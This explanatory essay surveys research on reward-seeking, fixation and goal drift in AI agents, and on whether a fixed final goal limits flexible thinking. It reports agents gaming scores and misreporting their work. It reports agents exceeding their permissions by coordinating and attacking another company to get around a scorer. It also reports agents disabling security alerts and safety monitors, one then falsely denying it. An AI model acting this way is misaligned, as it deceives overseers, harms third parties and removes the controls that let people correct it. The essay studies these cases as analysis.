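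If reward-seeking does grow during training, variety in the training may be part of the reason. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, uses a toy model to suggest that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. With enough variety, reward-seeking can prevail in the model even if it starts out very rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common, which should help researchers test such arguments.

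A simplified calculation shows why variety in training environments could matter. Suppose training lasts 1,000 rounds, and a habit becomes 1% more common after each round in which it is rewarded. One habit is a trick that works in only one environment. The other is figuring out what the grader rewards, which works in every environment but starts out a thousand times rarer.

| Number of environments | Rounds in which each trick pays off | Final ratio of grader-guessing to any one trick |
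|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 |
| 2 | 500 | 1 to 7 |
| 10 | 100 | 8 to 1 |

The rare habit never catches up when training uses one environment, but it overtakes every trick when the same total amount of training is spread across ten. Developers usually vary the training to make models more broadly capable, so this kind of motive could grow as models become more capable.

But the calculation favors anything that earns reward across tasks, such as checking one's work or, if graders reward it, trying to do what the instructions ask. Reward-seeking has an advantage over following instructions only where graders make mistakes. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that other motives similar to reward-seeking are about as plausible. For instance, a model that wanted to stay in use would also have reason to score well.

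A model whose only final goal was reward would still have reason to learn a wide range of skills. It would learn chemistry if that earned reward, just as the people in Yudkowsky's example would learn to make paperclips if that earned them money. Some evidence even suggests that attention to the grader helps. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a model's training reward fell when researchers suppressed its internal representation of graders.

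Nobody has shown that such a model exists, though. Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. They also treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in one setting and not in another. Even in their tests, which were designed to bring out the behavior, the o3 versions took actions aimed at the grader in only about 40% of cases.

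It is also unclear what a pure reward-seeker would do without a grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that the approval it seeks would then be undefined. The model could still write code and solve equations, but its training would be little guide to what it would use those abilities for.

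## Fixation and loss of direction in AI agents on long tasks

Training on checked answers mostly uses short problems. Developers also use language models as *agents*, which work toward a goal, sometimes for days, by taking one action after another, such as running a program and then reading the result. On tasks this long, an agent can hold on to an idea it should have dropped, or it can lose track of its goal. These opposite failures can be hard to tell apart from behavior alone, as with the people who ignored the plus or minus sign and kept reading from the same side of the screen.

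### Changed rules and familiar answers

Language models can do well on the standard test of rigidity in people. Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025) gave the Wisconsin card sorting test to three leading models of the time. The models adapted to rule changes at least as well as people do when they got the cards as text and could reason in writing before answering, but their scores depended heavily on those two conditions. The test is also famous, so the models' training data probably included the fact that the rule changes without warning, and knowing this makes the test much easier.

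Models have more trouble when a problem looks like a well-known one. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, by Jang and colleagues (2025), changed a condition in well-known puzzles and math problems so that the usual solution no longer worked. Models trained to reason at length often gave the usual solution anyway. Sometimes their reasoning mentioned the new condition but treated it as a mistake. That can be reasonable, since users do make mistakes, but here it produced wrong answers. Kim and colleagues (2025) found something similar with medical questions designed to trigger the Einstellung effect, on which physicians did better than the models.

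In one respect, these models did worse than the chess experts, who rejected a familiar move when it lost. But the models date from 2025 or earlier, and neither study gives any evidence that they were too fixated on getting the answer right.

### Agents stuck in one idea

More recent evidence comes from agents that repeatedly propose a solution, test it and use the result to decide what to try next. Papailiopoulos (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, found that when the same agent started the same task several times, its runs leveled off at very different scores, and much more computing time didn't close the gaps. The solutions within a run also tended to stay in one small region of the possibilities, which he calls an *idea basin*. This resembles the psychologists' picture of a ball stuck in a valley.

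His remedy is to replace the agent at regular intervals with several copies, each of which keeps all the files but none of the earlier conversation. After a set time, the copy with the best score continues. Across 13 research and engineering tasks, with the same computing budget, this method scored 66% higher than one long run and 44% higher than the best of several separate runs.

The copies had the same goal as the agent they replaced, so the goal can't have kept it in the basin. The old conversation is a likelier cause. But the method also picks a winner at every stage, which may account for some of the gain. Picking winners at the same intervals without clearing their conversations could separate the two effects.

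### Research with no known answer

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether agents could make a discovery that people had only just made. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe asking OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way of training language models. Each agent had 3,000 hours on specialized chips. Epoch AI compared their methods with SDPO, a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper.

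On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But the method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time, the part of the method that followed the task's rules achieved only 15% of SDPO's gain. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

When the agents stopped making progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs. Picking the best of several such runs makes a useless method look better. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above average. The agents' written reasoning shows that they knew the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). That makes the reruns less like perseveration than like what the students did when they found eight words and reported nine.

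A newer model, Claude Fable 5.1, may have made the opposite mistake. It had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and it started to build the technique but gave up after several negative experiments. Whether it gave up too soon depends on how often a good technique fails at first. Suppose it was 60% sure that SDPO would help, and that a useless technique fails every time. Three failures should lower its confidence to 16% if bugs make a good technique fail half the time, but only to 43% if they make it fail 80% of the time. With the malaria doctor's break-even point of 30%, it should quit in the first case and continue in the second. So an agent that cares just as much about success can still quit too early if it underestimates how often bugs in its own work cause failures.

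Epoch also tests models on work that its employees do, such as designing graphics and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye report that the best two models met 65% of the standards for human work. The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on ones that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited answer length so severely that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

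*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models the following month, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts and reuse existing ideas.

Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so what looks like fixation may be poor judgment. An agent that can't tell its first attempt is poor has no reason to make a second. Such an agent needs better judgment, and being more willing to abandon its ideas would help only by luck.

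The essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly distinguishes tasks whose success is easy to check, where agents have made progress, from the rest of research. This limit on what agents can do may be changing quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

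### Losing the thread

Backlund and Petersson (2025) built *Vending-Bench* to test whether agents can stay on course. An agent runs a simulated vending machine for months, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a $2 daily fee. Each step is easy, so the difficulty is in making sensible decisions repeatedly.

The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, started with $500 and ended with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But its worst run ended with less than $500. Every model had runs that failed, often after the model lost track of an order or acted as if a delivery had arrived when it hadn't. These failures were not clearly related to when the model's memory filled up.

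In one run, the agent wrongly concluded that the business had failed and tried to close it. When the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to report the charges to the FBI as a crime. The agent had lost the goal of making money and was fixated on a false belief, so loss of direction and fixation can happen together.

Later models did much better. In February 2026, Andon Labs, which made the test, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 finished a simulated year in a second version with an average of about $8,000, again starting with $500. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximize its balance. It stayed focused on that goal, even promising a customer a refund and then deciding to keep the money.

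*Goal drift* is a gradual movement away from an assigned goal. Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal and then exposed them to pressure to pursue something else. The best agent kept to its goal almost perfectly through more than 100,000 *tokens*, the pieces of words that models read and write, but all the agents drifted to some extent. As the record of the task got longer, the agents became more likely to continue whatever pattern it contained, and this tendency was correlated with drift.

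If that is the cause, an agent may drift from its goal *because* its behavior is rigid. The doctor who keeps prescribing a useless drug is in a similar position. Strengthening his commitment to ending malaria might be the best way to get him to change the prescription.

### Consistent errors and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of a model's error comes from each kind of failure. They asked models the same question at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

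error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much the answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*.

Suppose the malaria clinic needs 100 bed nets, and its manager asks three models four times each how many to order.

| Answers | Average squared error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
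|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130, 130, 130, 130 | 900 | 900 | 0 | 0% |
| 70, 130, 70, 130 | 900 | 0 | 900 | 100% |
| 110, 130, 110, 130 | 500 | 400 | 100 | 20% |

The first two models are equally inaccurate on average, but the first behaves as if it were aiming for 130, while the second doesn't seem to be aiming for any particular wrong number.

Hägele and colleagues used versions of this formula for multiple-choice questions and for programming tasks, where they recorded which tests the model's code passed. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. In all of these models, errors were more incoherent on questions that took more reasoning or more actions.

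Those questions were also harder, which could explain the result. So the researchers took many answers to the same question and compared the longer half of them with the shorter half. The longer answers were clearly more incoherent, but about equally accurate. However, giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning alone therefore doesn't seem to cause incoherence. A model that reasons for an unusually long time may already have lost direction.

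Larger models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest ones, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when variance falls, if bias² falls by a larger proportion. For example, if a larger model cuts bias² from 60 to 15 and variance from 40 to 25, its incoherence rises from 40% to 62.5%.

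In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers suggest that the networks learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to keep aiming for it over many steps.

Random errors are also easier to fix, in principle. Averaging the answers from E attempts divides the variance by E but doesn't change the bias, which the researchers confirmed with o4-mini. If the manager averaged each model's answers, the second model in the table would do very well, but the first would still order 130 nets. An agent acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo an action and try again.

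Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that advanced AI's failures on complex tasks will usually resemble industrial accidents and only rarely the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They also argue that systems that act as optimizers of a fixed goal are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems, so nobody should expect to get one without considerable effort. This second argument is weaker than it sounds, because training reliably produces systems that write grammatical English, which are also a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems.

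A more serious limit on the prediction, noted in the paper, is that the score in the tests matched what the researchers wanted. When a developer rewards the wrong thing, a more capable model should get better at producing it, and consistent error could come to make up most of its total error. A consistent error on a science question also needn't involve a goal, since the model may have learned something false about chemistry.

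### Agents that went past their permissions

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a very difficult cybersecurity test. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them contacted one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

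Many of these agents had impossible tasks because of flaws the test's creators hadn't noticed. They still tried to get a passing score. They soon found a general way to produce the answers without doing the tasks, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had got them. They spent most of their joint effort over the next few days trying to get around this check, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never turned on such a check.

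These agents were persistent but flexible. They divided up the work, tried several approaches at once and made rules for coordinating. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), one agent that was running out of its computing budget handed its work to a successor with more, which then assigned jobs to others. The group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. This case is evidence against the view that a system pursuing a score is too narrowly focused to organize work.

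Even by their own standard, though, the agents wasted a lot of effort. They probably would have passed if they had submitted their early answers. Their mistake came from a false belief about the scorer, which they formed by reading the paper that described the test. They did look for evidence about it, and some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to get it for the group.

Those sacrifices also make it harder to identify the agents' goals. An agent whose only final goal was its own score would have little reason to risk it for others, unless it expected to benefit later. Although the agents put great effort into hiding their cheating from the scorer, they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). This behavior resembles the reward-seeking that researchers have measured in training, but the investigation doesn't establish a single motive.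 It covered seven days of behavior, and the investigators had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading.

By OpenAI's standard, the agents failed completely. The company wanted to know how well its models could do a set of tasks, but it got a test it couldn't trust and an attack on another company. An agent with an impossible task would have been most useful if it had said so and stopped, much as the students with unsolvable anagrams should have moved on to the next one. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model that OpenAI calls "highly-persistent", and only about 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers value persistence because it helps agents finish long tasks, but it is harmful when an agent should give up.

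The attack also doesn't fit well with the view of AI failure as an industrial accident. Random errors by hundreds of separate agents should mostly cancel out, but these agents pushed in the same direction for days. Once they could talk to each other, though, their errors were no longer independent, and one agent's odd idea could become everyone's plan. Measuring how one model answers the same question 30 times can't show how ideas spread between agents.

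Two smaller incidents in October involved agents doing ordinary programming work for OpenAI. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes one agent that had been told not to send messages while it searched a workplace chat. During a later repair, it treated that instruction as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team. The other agent was moving a program to a new system. It removed the program's safety monitor so that the result would match an example, then told the user that it hadn't removed anything.

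The first agent kept applying an instruction long after the situation it was meant for had passed, a bit like someone who keeps sorting cards by an old rule. Narrowed attention doesn't explain either case, because both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards and decided that their instructions allowed them not to.

OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company hadn't determined whether the agents were overzealous about following instructions or tended to evade monitoring. Overzealousness alone doesn't easily explain the false denial, though an agent that had lost track of its own changes might make the same denial. One could distinguish overzealousness from evasion by giving agents similar jobs in which removing the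 monitor doesn't help. An overzealous agent should then leave the monitor alone, while one inclined to evade monitoring would still have a reason to remove it.

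## Can an agent with one fixed final goal still think flexibly?

As far as anyone knows, none of the AI agents in those incidents had a fixed final goal. People rarely have one either, since their goals tend to shift over a lifetime. So there is little direct evidence on whether such a goal would make an agent rigid, and the dispute is mostly theoretical.

Those who think a fixed final goal wouldn't limit an agent's thinking usually argue that learning is useful for achieving the goal. Yudkowsky argues that a paperclip maximizer would learn physics even if it had no curiosity and only wanted to look at paperclips, because physics would help it make more of them. He points out that anyone who calls its ignorance of electromagnetism a handicap has identified a better way to make paperclips. If the machine is at least as good as we are at working out what leads to more paperclips, it will notice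 this too.

For the same reason, the machine would be patient and willing to change its plans. It would spend years on research before making a single clip, or scrap its factory to build a better one, if that led to more clips in the end.

### How many paperclips is a test worth?

Suppose the machine has one coil of wire and two ways to use it. Method A makes 100 clips for certain. Method B makes 180 if the wire is soft and 40 if it is brittle, and the machine assigns the two cases equal probability. It can test the wire before choosing.

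| | Soft wire | Brittle wire | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use method A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Use method B | 180 | 40 | 110 |
| Test, then choose | 180 | 100 | 140 |

Without the test, the machine should use method B, with an expected output of 110 clips. With the test, it uses B on soft wire and A on brittle wire, which raises the expected output to 140. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips will therefore sacrifice up to 30 clips to learn which type of wire it has.

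A less reliable test is worth less.

| How often the test is right | Average clips after testing | What the test is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 140 | 30 |
| 80% | 126 | 16 |
| 60% | 112 | 2 |
| 55% | 110 | 0 |

In the last row, method B still averages 103 clips when the test indicates brittle wire, so the machine uses B whatever the result, and the test neither helps nor harms.

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that this holds in general: for an ideal agent, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, shows that before Good, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931, and the philosopher Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note he never published.

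The proof is short. Let P(e) be the probability of each test result e, and let V(a, e) be the average number of clips from action a when the result is e. An agent that chooses now must pick one action for all the results:

value of choosing now = max over a of [ sum over e of P(e) × V(a, e) ]

An agent that tests first can pick a different action for each result:

value of testing first = sum over e of P(e) × [ max over a of V(a, e) ]

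Let a* be the best action without the test. After any result, the agent can still choose a*, so it will choose something at least as good. Each term in the second sum is then at least as large as the matching term for a* in the first, so the second total is at least as large as the first. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to taxes. A government that picks the best tax system for each state can't do worse than one that picks a single system for the whole country, because it could give every state that same system.

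The gain from a test is above zero only if some possible result would make the agent prefer a different action. An agent that would use method B whatever the result gains nothing from the test. A fixed final goal therefore gives an agent a reason to spend resources on information only if its plan can still change.

The proof doesn't depend on what is being counted, so it works equally well for malaria cases prevented. However, it concerns averages. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, points out that even true evidence can mislead. With the 80% test, one time in ten the wire will be soft but the test will report it as brittle, and the machine will make 100 clips when it could have made 180.

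### Paying to explore

An agent may have to try a worse-looking action to get information. Suppose the machine is choosing between method A and a new method C, which has an equal chance of making either 160 or 20 clips per coil. C averages 90 clips, fewer than A, so the machine should use A if it has only one coil.

With ten identical coils, the machine should try C on the first, which will yield 90 clips on average. If C works, the machine gets 160 clips from each of the other nine, and if it doesn't, the machine goes back to A and gets 100 from each. Those nine coils average 130 each, so the expected total is 1,260, compared with 1,000 for using A throughout. Even with two coils, trying C first is better, with an average of 220 clips compared with 200.

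The more paperclips an agent expects to make later, the more effort it should put into learning now. For example, a machine aiming to turn a planet into paperclips would find physics very useful.

### Where free information can hurt

Some conditions of Good's theorem fail in practice. As Ahmed and Salow stress, information is "free" only if getting it uses up nothing of value, including time. Looking also mustn't change what the agent is looking at. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms gives the example of an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is.

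The agent also has to trust itself to use the information properly. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that an agent that doubts this can be right to refuse free information. If the paperclip machine got its test results backwards, it would use A on soft wire and B on brittle wire and average only 70 clips. If it thinks the chance of this mistake is above about 43%, it should skip the test, because testing would then average fewer than the 110 clips it expects without the test.

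An agent with limited senses may also do better without some evidence. Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock with 60 unmarked positions and a viewer who can place the hand only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, she can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so she will think an even number more likely, and she will be wrong. The same thing happens at every position, so if she planned to bet on odd or even, she would do better not to look. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that philosophers disagree about whether evidence works this way.

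None of these problems comes from having only one goal. An agent with twenty goals can also light its only match or misread a test. In one case, a simple goal even helps. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes someone who wants to enjoy a crime novel and would be worse off knowing who the villain is. A paperclip maximizer has no such reason to avoid information, because its goal doesn't depend on suspense.

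### When the agent can't work everything out

A more serious objection is that the theorem describes an ideal agent. A bounded agent that had to calculate the value of everything it might learn would have no time left to learn anything. Some of the limited programs in the optimal reward experiments did better with an extra drive for this reason. Perhaps an agent that wants knowledge for its own sake will always outdo one that has to work out why knowledge is useful.

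Defenders of the orthogonality thesis reply that competent agents constantly work out whether their steps serve a larger goal. To make a huge number of paperclips, a machine needs metal, which requires mines and railways, and so on down to moving one lever on one crane. Each step has to serve the one above it without undermining any goal further up. An agent that wanted metal for its own sake would need the same mines, railways and cranes, and would also have to check its steps against its goal. Most of the thinking goes into problems such as how to build a railway, which are equally hard for both agents.

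If designing the railway takes 1,000 hours of computing and checking that it will lead to more paperclips takes another 50, the machine uses 5% more computing time than one that never checks. But the machine that never checks may build a well-designed railway that goes to the wrong place. Similarly, the best chess programs judge each move by its effect on the chance of winning, rather than having separate goals of protecting the queen and controlling the center.

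This reply works well for metal, which a paperclip maker obviously needs, but less well for knowledge whose use nobody can foresee. Much of number theory had no practical use for centuries before it became the basis of a lot of modern encryption. A machine that judged each theorem by how many paperclips it would help make would probably not have studied it.

But the machine doesn't have to estimate how useful each theorem will be. If such research has proved useful often enough in the past, it can set aside a tenth of its time to follow its curiosity, much as governments fund basic research without knowing which projects will succeed. It then needs only a rough estimate of how useful curiosity is overall. An agent that values knowledge for its own sake doesn't need even that, though it may spend far too long on things that never help.

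The essay *Orthogonality is expensive* argues that flexibility also takes a lot of computing. A program can keep its picture of the world, its planner and its goal in separate parts, so that someone could swap in a new goal and the rest would still work. But the program then has to plan from scratch at every step. Learning directly which actions serve one goal, and ignoring everything irrelevant to it, takes less computing.

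Even an agent with one fixed goal needs to think flexibly if its world keeps changing, because what is relevant to the goal can change. A delivery robot that has learned only a series of turns to one office uses few resources, but it gets stuck when someone closes a corridor. A robot with a map can find another way to the same office. The essay is mainly about the resources an agent needs to be able to switch goals, which seems to favor an agent that never switches. In a stable world, an efficient designer may go further and build something close to a fixed plan.

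### Goals that shift with understanding

The *obliqueness thesis* more directly challenges the idea of a fixed final goal. It holds that agents' goals tend to change somewhat as they get smarter, because minds don't divide neatly into beliefs that learning updates and values that it leaves alone. This contradicts both the strong orthogonality thesis, which implies that goals and intelligence are independent, and the view that all highly intelligent agents must converge on the same goals.

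One argument is that agents describe their goals in concepts that learning can overturn. The word "malaria" comes from the Italian for "bad air", and in 1870 many doctors blamed the disease on vapors from swamps. A doctor of that time who wanted only to end malaria would have learned by 1900 that a parasite causes it and that mosquitoes carry it. Some of the fevers she had called malaria would have turned out to be other diseases. She would have had to decide whether she still wanted to end those too, and her original goal wouldn't have settled the question. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer would have to decide whether clips too small to hold paper count as paperclips.

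Bounded agents also tend to have inconsistent preferences. Someone might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. Thinking harder can reveal the inconsistency, but not which preference should change. It can also be hard to tell which part of a mind is the goal. An agent that sees a 20% chance of losing 10 clips will often act like one that sees a 40% chance of losing 5, so an observer may not be able to tell an unusual belief from an unusual value.

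These arguments are good reasons to doubt that any real agent's goal would be perfectly fixed, but much weaker reasons to think that keeping a goal stable makes an agent less capable. The doctor's old idea of malaria didn't stop her from learning about the parasite, and wanting to end the disease gave her a reason to look for its cause. She could keep her goal in a revised form. How much a goal would change as an agent became more intelligent is an open question, and supporters of the thesis have no measure of it.

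### Knowing what the designers meant

Richard Loosemore (2014) thinks that a machine that couldn't see its goal had gone wrong would make the same kind of mistake everywhere else. His paper *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* discusses a familiar story in which an AI told to maximize human happiness decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical. Its engineers explain that this plan comes from a design error, but the AI carries on.

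Loosemore argues that such a machine would have to treat its own conclusions as infallible. But an intelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague, its probabilities may be wrong and it often has to cut its reasoning short. He thinks it would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to consider more of the context.

The usual reply is that the engineers could be pointing out a mistaken belief or a mistaken goal. If they tell a paperclip maximizer that its steel is too weak, they are correcting a belief, and it has a reason to listen because it will make fewer clips if it ignores them. If they tell it that they never wanted so many paperclips, it can agree and still have no reason to stop. The outreach worker was in the same position when the clinic paid her for each net.

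There is some evidence that AI systems can know that what they are doing isn't the purpose of a task and still do it competently. The agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity test tried to hide their cheating, so they presumably knew it wasn't what the test was for, but they still cooperated well.

Loosemore suggests that part of the AI's program could check its plans against what the programmers say they intended. He quotes Yudkowsky's answer that an AI told to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore reasonably asks why the AI would do that before checking with them. The answer depends on the rule, because changing the programmers could satisfy a rule to obtain their approval but would violate a rule to do nothing until the unaltered programmers have agreed.

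His objection is strongest against a machine whose goal is to do what its engineers meant. Their complaint is evidence about that goal, so ignoring it would be as incompetent as ignoring the warning about weak steel. A paperclip maximizer has a different goal, so the objection doesn't show that it would reason badly about paperclips.

### Why stop at the goal?

Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can question everything else wouldn't question its goal. A chess program could threaten people only if it could notice things outside the game, such as its need for electricity to keep winning.

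Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders. The general has to keep working out which problem matters now, and she may give up a battle to win the war. If a machine can think like the general, Müller and Cannon see no reason why it wouldn't also ask whether winning at chess is worthwhile. They imagine an extremely intelligent Go program. On the usual account, it could work out that robbing a bank would let it bribe its opponent, but it could never conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go.

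Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could consider all of these thoughts. A paperclip maximizer could ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal than making paperclips. But it would need a standard for comparing the two goals, and its current goal gives it one, the number of paperclips. By that standard, switching is usually a mistake.

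An agent can also consider a thought without accepting it. Häggström notes that greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If someone told the Go program that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, it might well agree but answer, "Yes, but so what".

Müller and Cannon's own example seems to show that an agent with one fixed final goal can still think flexibly. Their general gives up a battle because she wants to win the war, so she can be flexible about battles without questioning the war itself.

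Häggström concedes that his reply fails if there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would then feel compelled to follow. He doubts this, but philosophers disagree about every part of this claim. He also admits that his argument is a little circular. If a machine gave up paperclips after reflecting on them, he would say that paperclips had never been its final goal, but this assumes that stable final goals are possible.

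Müller and Cannon's argument, if correct, would show that highly intelligent agents don't keep pointless goals, but not that such goals make agents stupid. For that, they would have to show that whatever kept a machine attached to paperclips also damaged the rest of its thinking. On Häggström's account, nothing has to block the machine's thinking, because it considers the alternative goal and rejects it.

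Häggström also describes a paperclip maximizer that chooses to give up its goal. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy it, and every paperclip within reach, unless it rewrites itself to care about ecosystems. If it complies, the other AI will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips. The maximizer works out that complying will lead to more paperclips, so it agrees to the rewrite.

### Aims that suffer from being pursued

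Wanting something can make it harder to get. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick described a "paradox of hedonism", in which people who think too much about their own pleasure get less of it than people who become absorbed in other things. He thought people could still make pleasure their goal, since someone who knows about this problem can deliberately take up absorbing activities.

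Derek Parfit extended the idea in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He called a theory *indirectly self-defeating* if trying to achieve the aims it gives people makes them achieve those aims less well. One of his examples is Kate, a writer who wants above all to write good books. She sometimes works until she collapses from exhaustion, which is bad for her happiness. But if she cared less about the books, she would find the work boring and be less happy overall. If happiness is what's best for her, she does better by wanting something else more than happiness. Parfit didn't think this refuted theories on which people should pursue their own happiness, because on those theories Kate should also keep her love of writing.

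Thinking about happiness can spoil it, because happiness depends partly on what a person is thinking about. The goal of making paperclips is less vulnerable to this problem, because a machine's thoughts about paperclips don't damage them.

But a paperclip maximizer could still defeat itself in other ways. Parfit imagines a driver stranded in the desert who always does what will be best for himself and can't lie convincingly. A stranger would rescue him in return for a reward when they got home. But the driver knows that once home he would have nothing to gain by paying. He can't make a believable promise, so the stranger drives away. A paperclip maximizer whose code anyone could read would have the same trouble buying steel on credit. It might get more steel if it changed itself to keep its promises even when breaking them would produce more clips.

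Focusing on a goal can also use up attention that the task needs. In a 1984 article on moral alienation, the philosopher Peter Railton described a tennis player whose obsession with winning keeps him from playing his best. On a coach's advice, he learns to love the game itself and thinks less about the result. He plays better, and he would have abandoned this approach if it hadn't improved his play.

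Railton used cases like this to defend *consequentialism*, the view that the right act is the one with the best results. He argued that a consequentialist doesn't have to calculate results all the time. She can love her friends for their own sake, as long as she would change how she lives if she came to believe it was making things worse overall. Similarly, an agent with one final goal could acquire a love of physics or a habit of keeping promises because having them serves the goal, and then act on them without thinking about the goal.

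### What is left of "fixated"?

An agent with one fixed final goal that still thinks flexibly would be hard to recognize as fixated. Suppose the malaria doctor comes to love mosquito genetics and stays late in the laboratory out of pure interest. A visitor who watched her for a month would see a curious person with a favorite subject. Her fixed goal of ending malaria would become visible only if genetics turned out to be useless against the disease. If she then dropped the subject, that would show that her interest in it had always depended on its usefulness for ending malaria.

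This control has a drawback. The tennis player can't ask after every point whether loving the game is helping him win, because then he would be thinking about winning again. But if he never asks, he may keep playing happily long after his results have declined.

Suppose the doctor needs one day to review whether her genetics work is still useful. Each month there is a 1% chance that it stops being useful, and after that it wastes 20 days a month until her next review. Reviewing it every month uses about 1.1 days a month on average, counting both the reviews and the wasted work. Reviewing it once a year uses about 1.3 days a month, and reviewing it every three months uses only about 0.6. A bounded agent with one goal therefore has good reason not to think about that goal most of the time.

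The agent may also review a subgoal, find that it doesn't serve the final goal, and keep it anyway. The doctor might learn that her work in genetics will never help against malaria but find that she can't bear to give it up. She would then have a second final goal, which began as a means to the first.

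## Would training, overseers and rivals weed out fixated AI?

Even if an agent with one fixed final goal can think flexibly, it might not last. Someone who accepts the orthogonality thesis can still doubt that a paperclip maximizer would ever achieve much.

### Why would one goal be in charge?

A chess program beats a grandmaster because of its skill at chess. If it were playing only to raise money for paperclips, that goal wouldn't help it choose its moves. Broader abilities, such as planning or guessing what people think, work in much the same way. An AI could have all of them without one unchanging goal that determines when it uses them. Some writers call an AI with such a goal a *wrapper mind*, because they picture the goal as a wrapper around everything else.

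Humans are evidence that intelligence doesn't require a fixed goal. We became far more capable than other apes, but our goals still change. A child who loves spaceships at eight may love engineering at eighteen and theoretical physics at thirty, and we wouldn't think something had gone wrong with her. Bostrom's argument that agents protect their final goals explains why an AI that was already a wrapper mind would remain one, but it doesn't explain why an AI would become one in the first place.

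The usual reply is that goals start out unstable and become stable because stable agents get more done. Suppose a machine wants paperclips on odd days and staples on even days. It can make 100 of either in a day, but it spends half of each day melting down what it made the day before. After ten days, it has 50 staples and no clips. If it had left its earlier work alone, it would have 500 of each. It would prefer that outcome on both odd and even days, so on any day it has a reason to rewrite itself to value both clips and staples every day. An agent with unstable goals can therefore have a reason to make them stable.

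This seems right about the direction of the pressure but doesn't establish its strength. People also waste effort on conflicting goals, and most never settle on one. An AI might be able to edit itself more easily, but a series of repairs may not make it consistent. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices the conflict between oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. But it still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so its preferences still go in a circle.

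The pressure is also toward a fixed goal, which need not be narrow. The machine in the example ended up with a goal that included both clips and staples. An AI with hundreds of half-formed drives might settle on a goal that includes most of them, which would be very different from pursuing only paperclips.

### The trouble with being a fanatic

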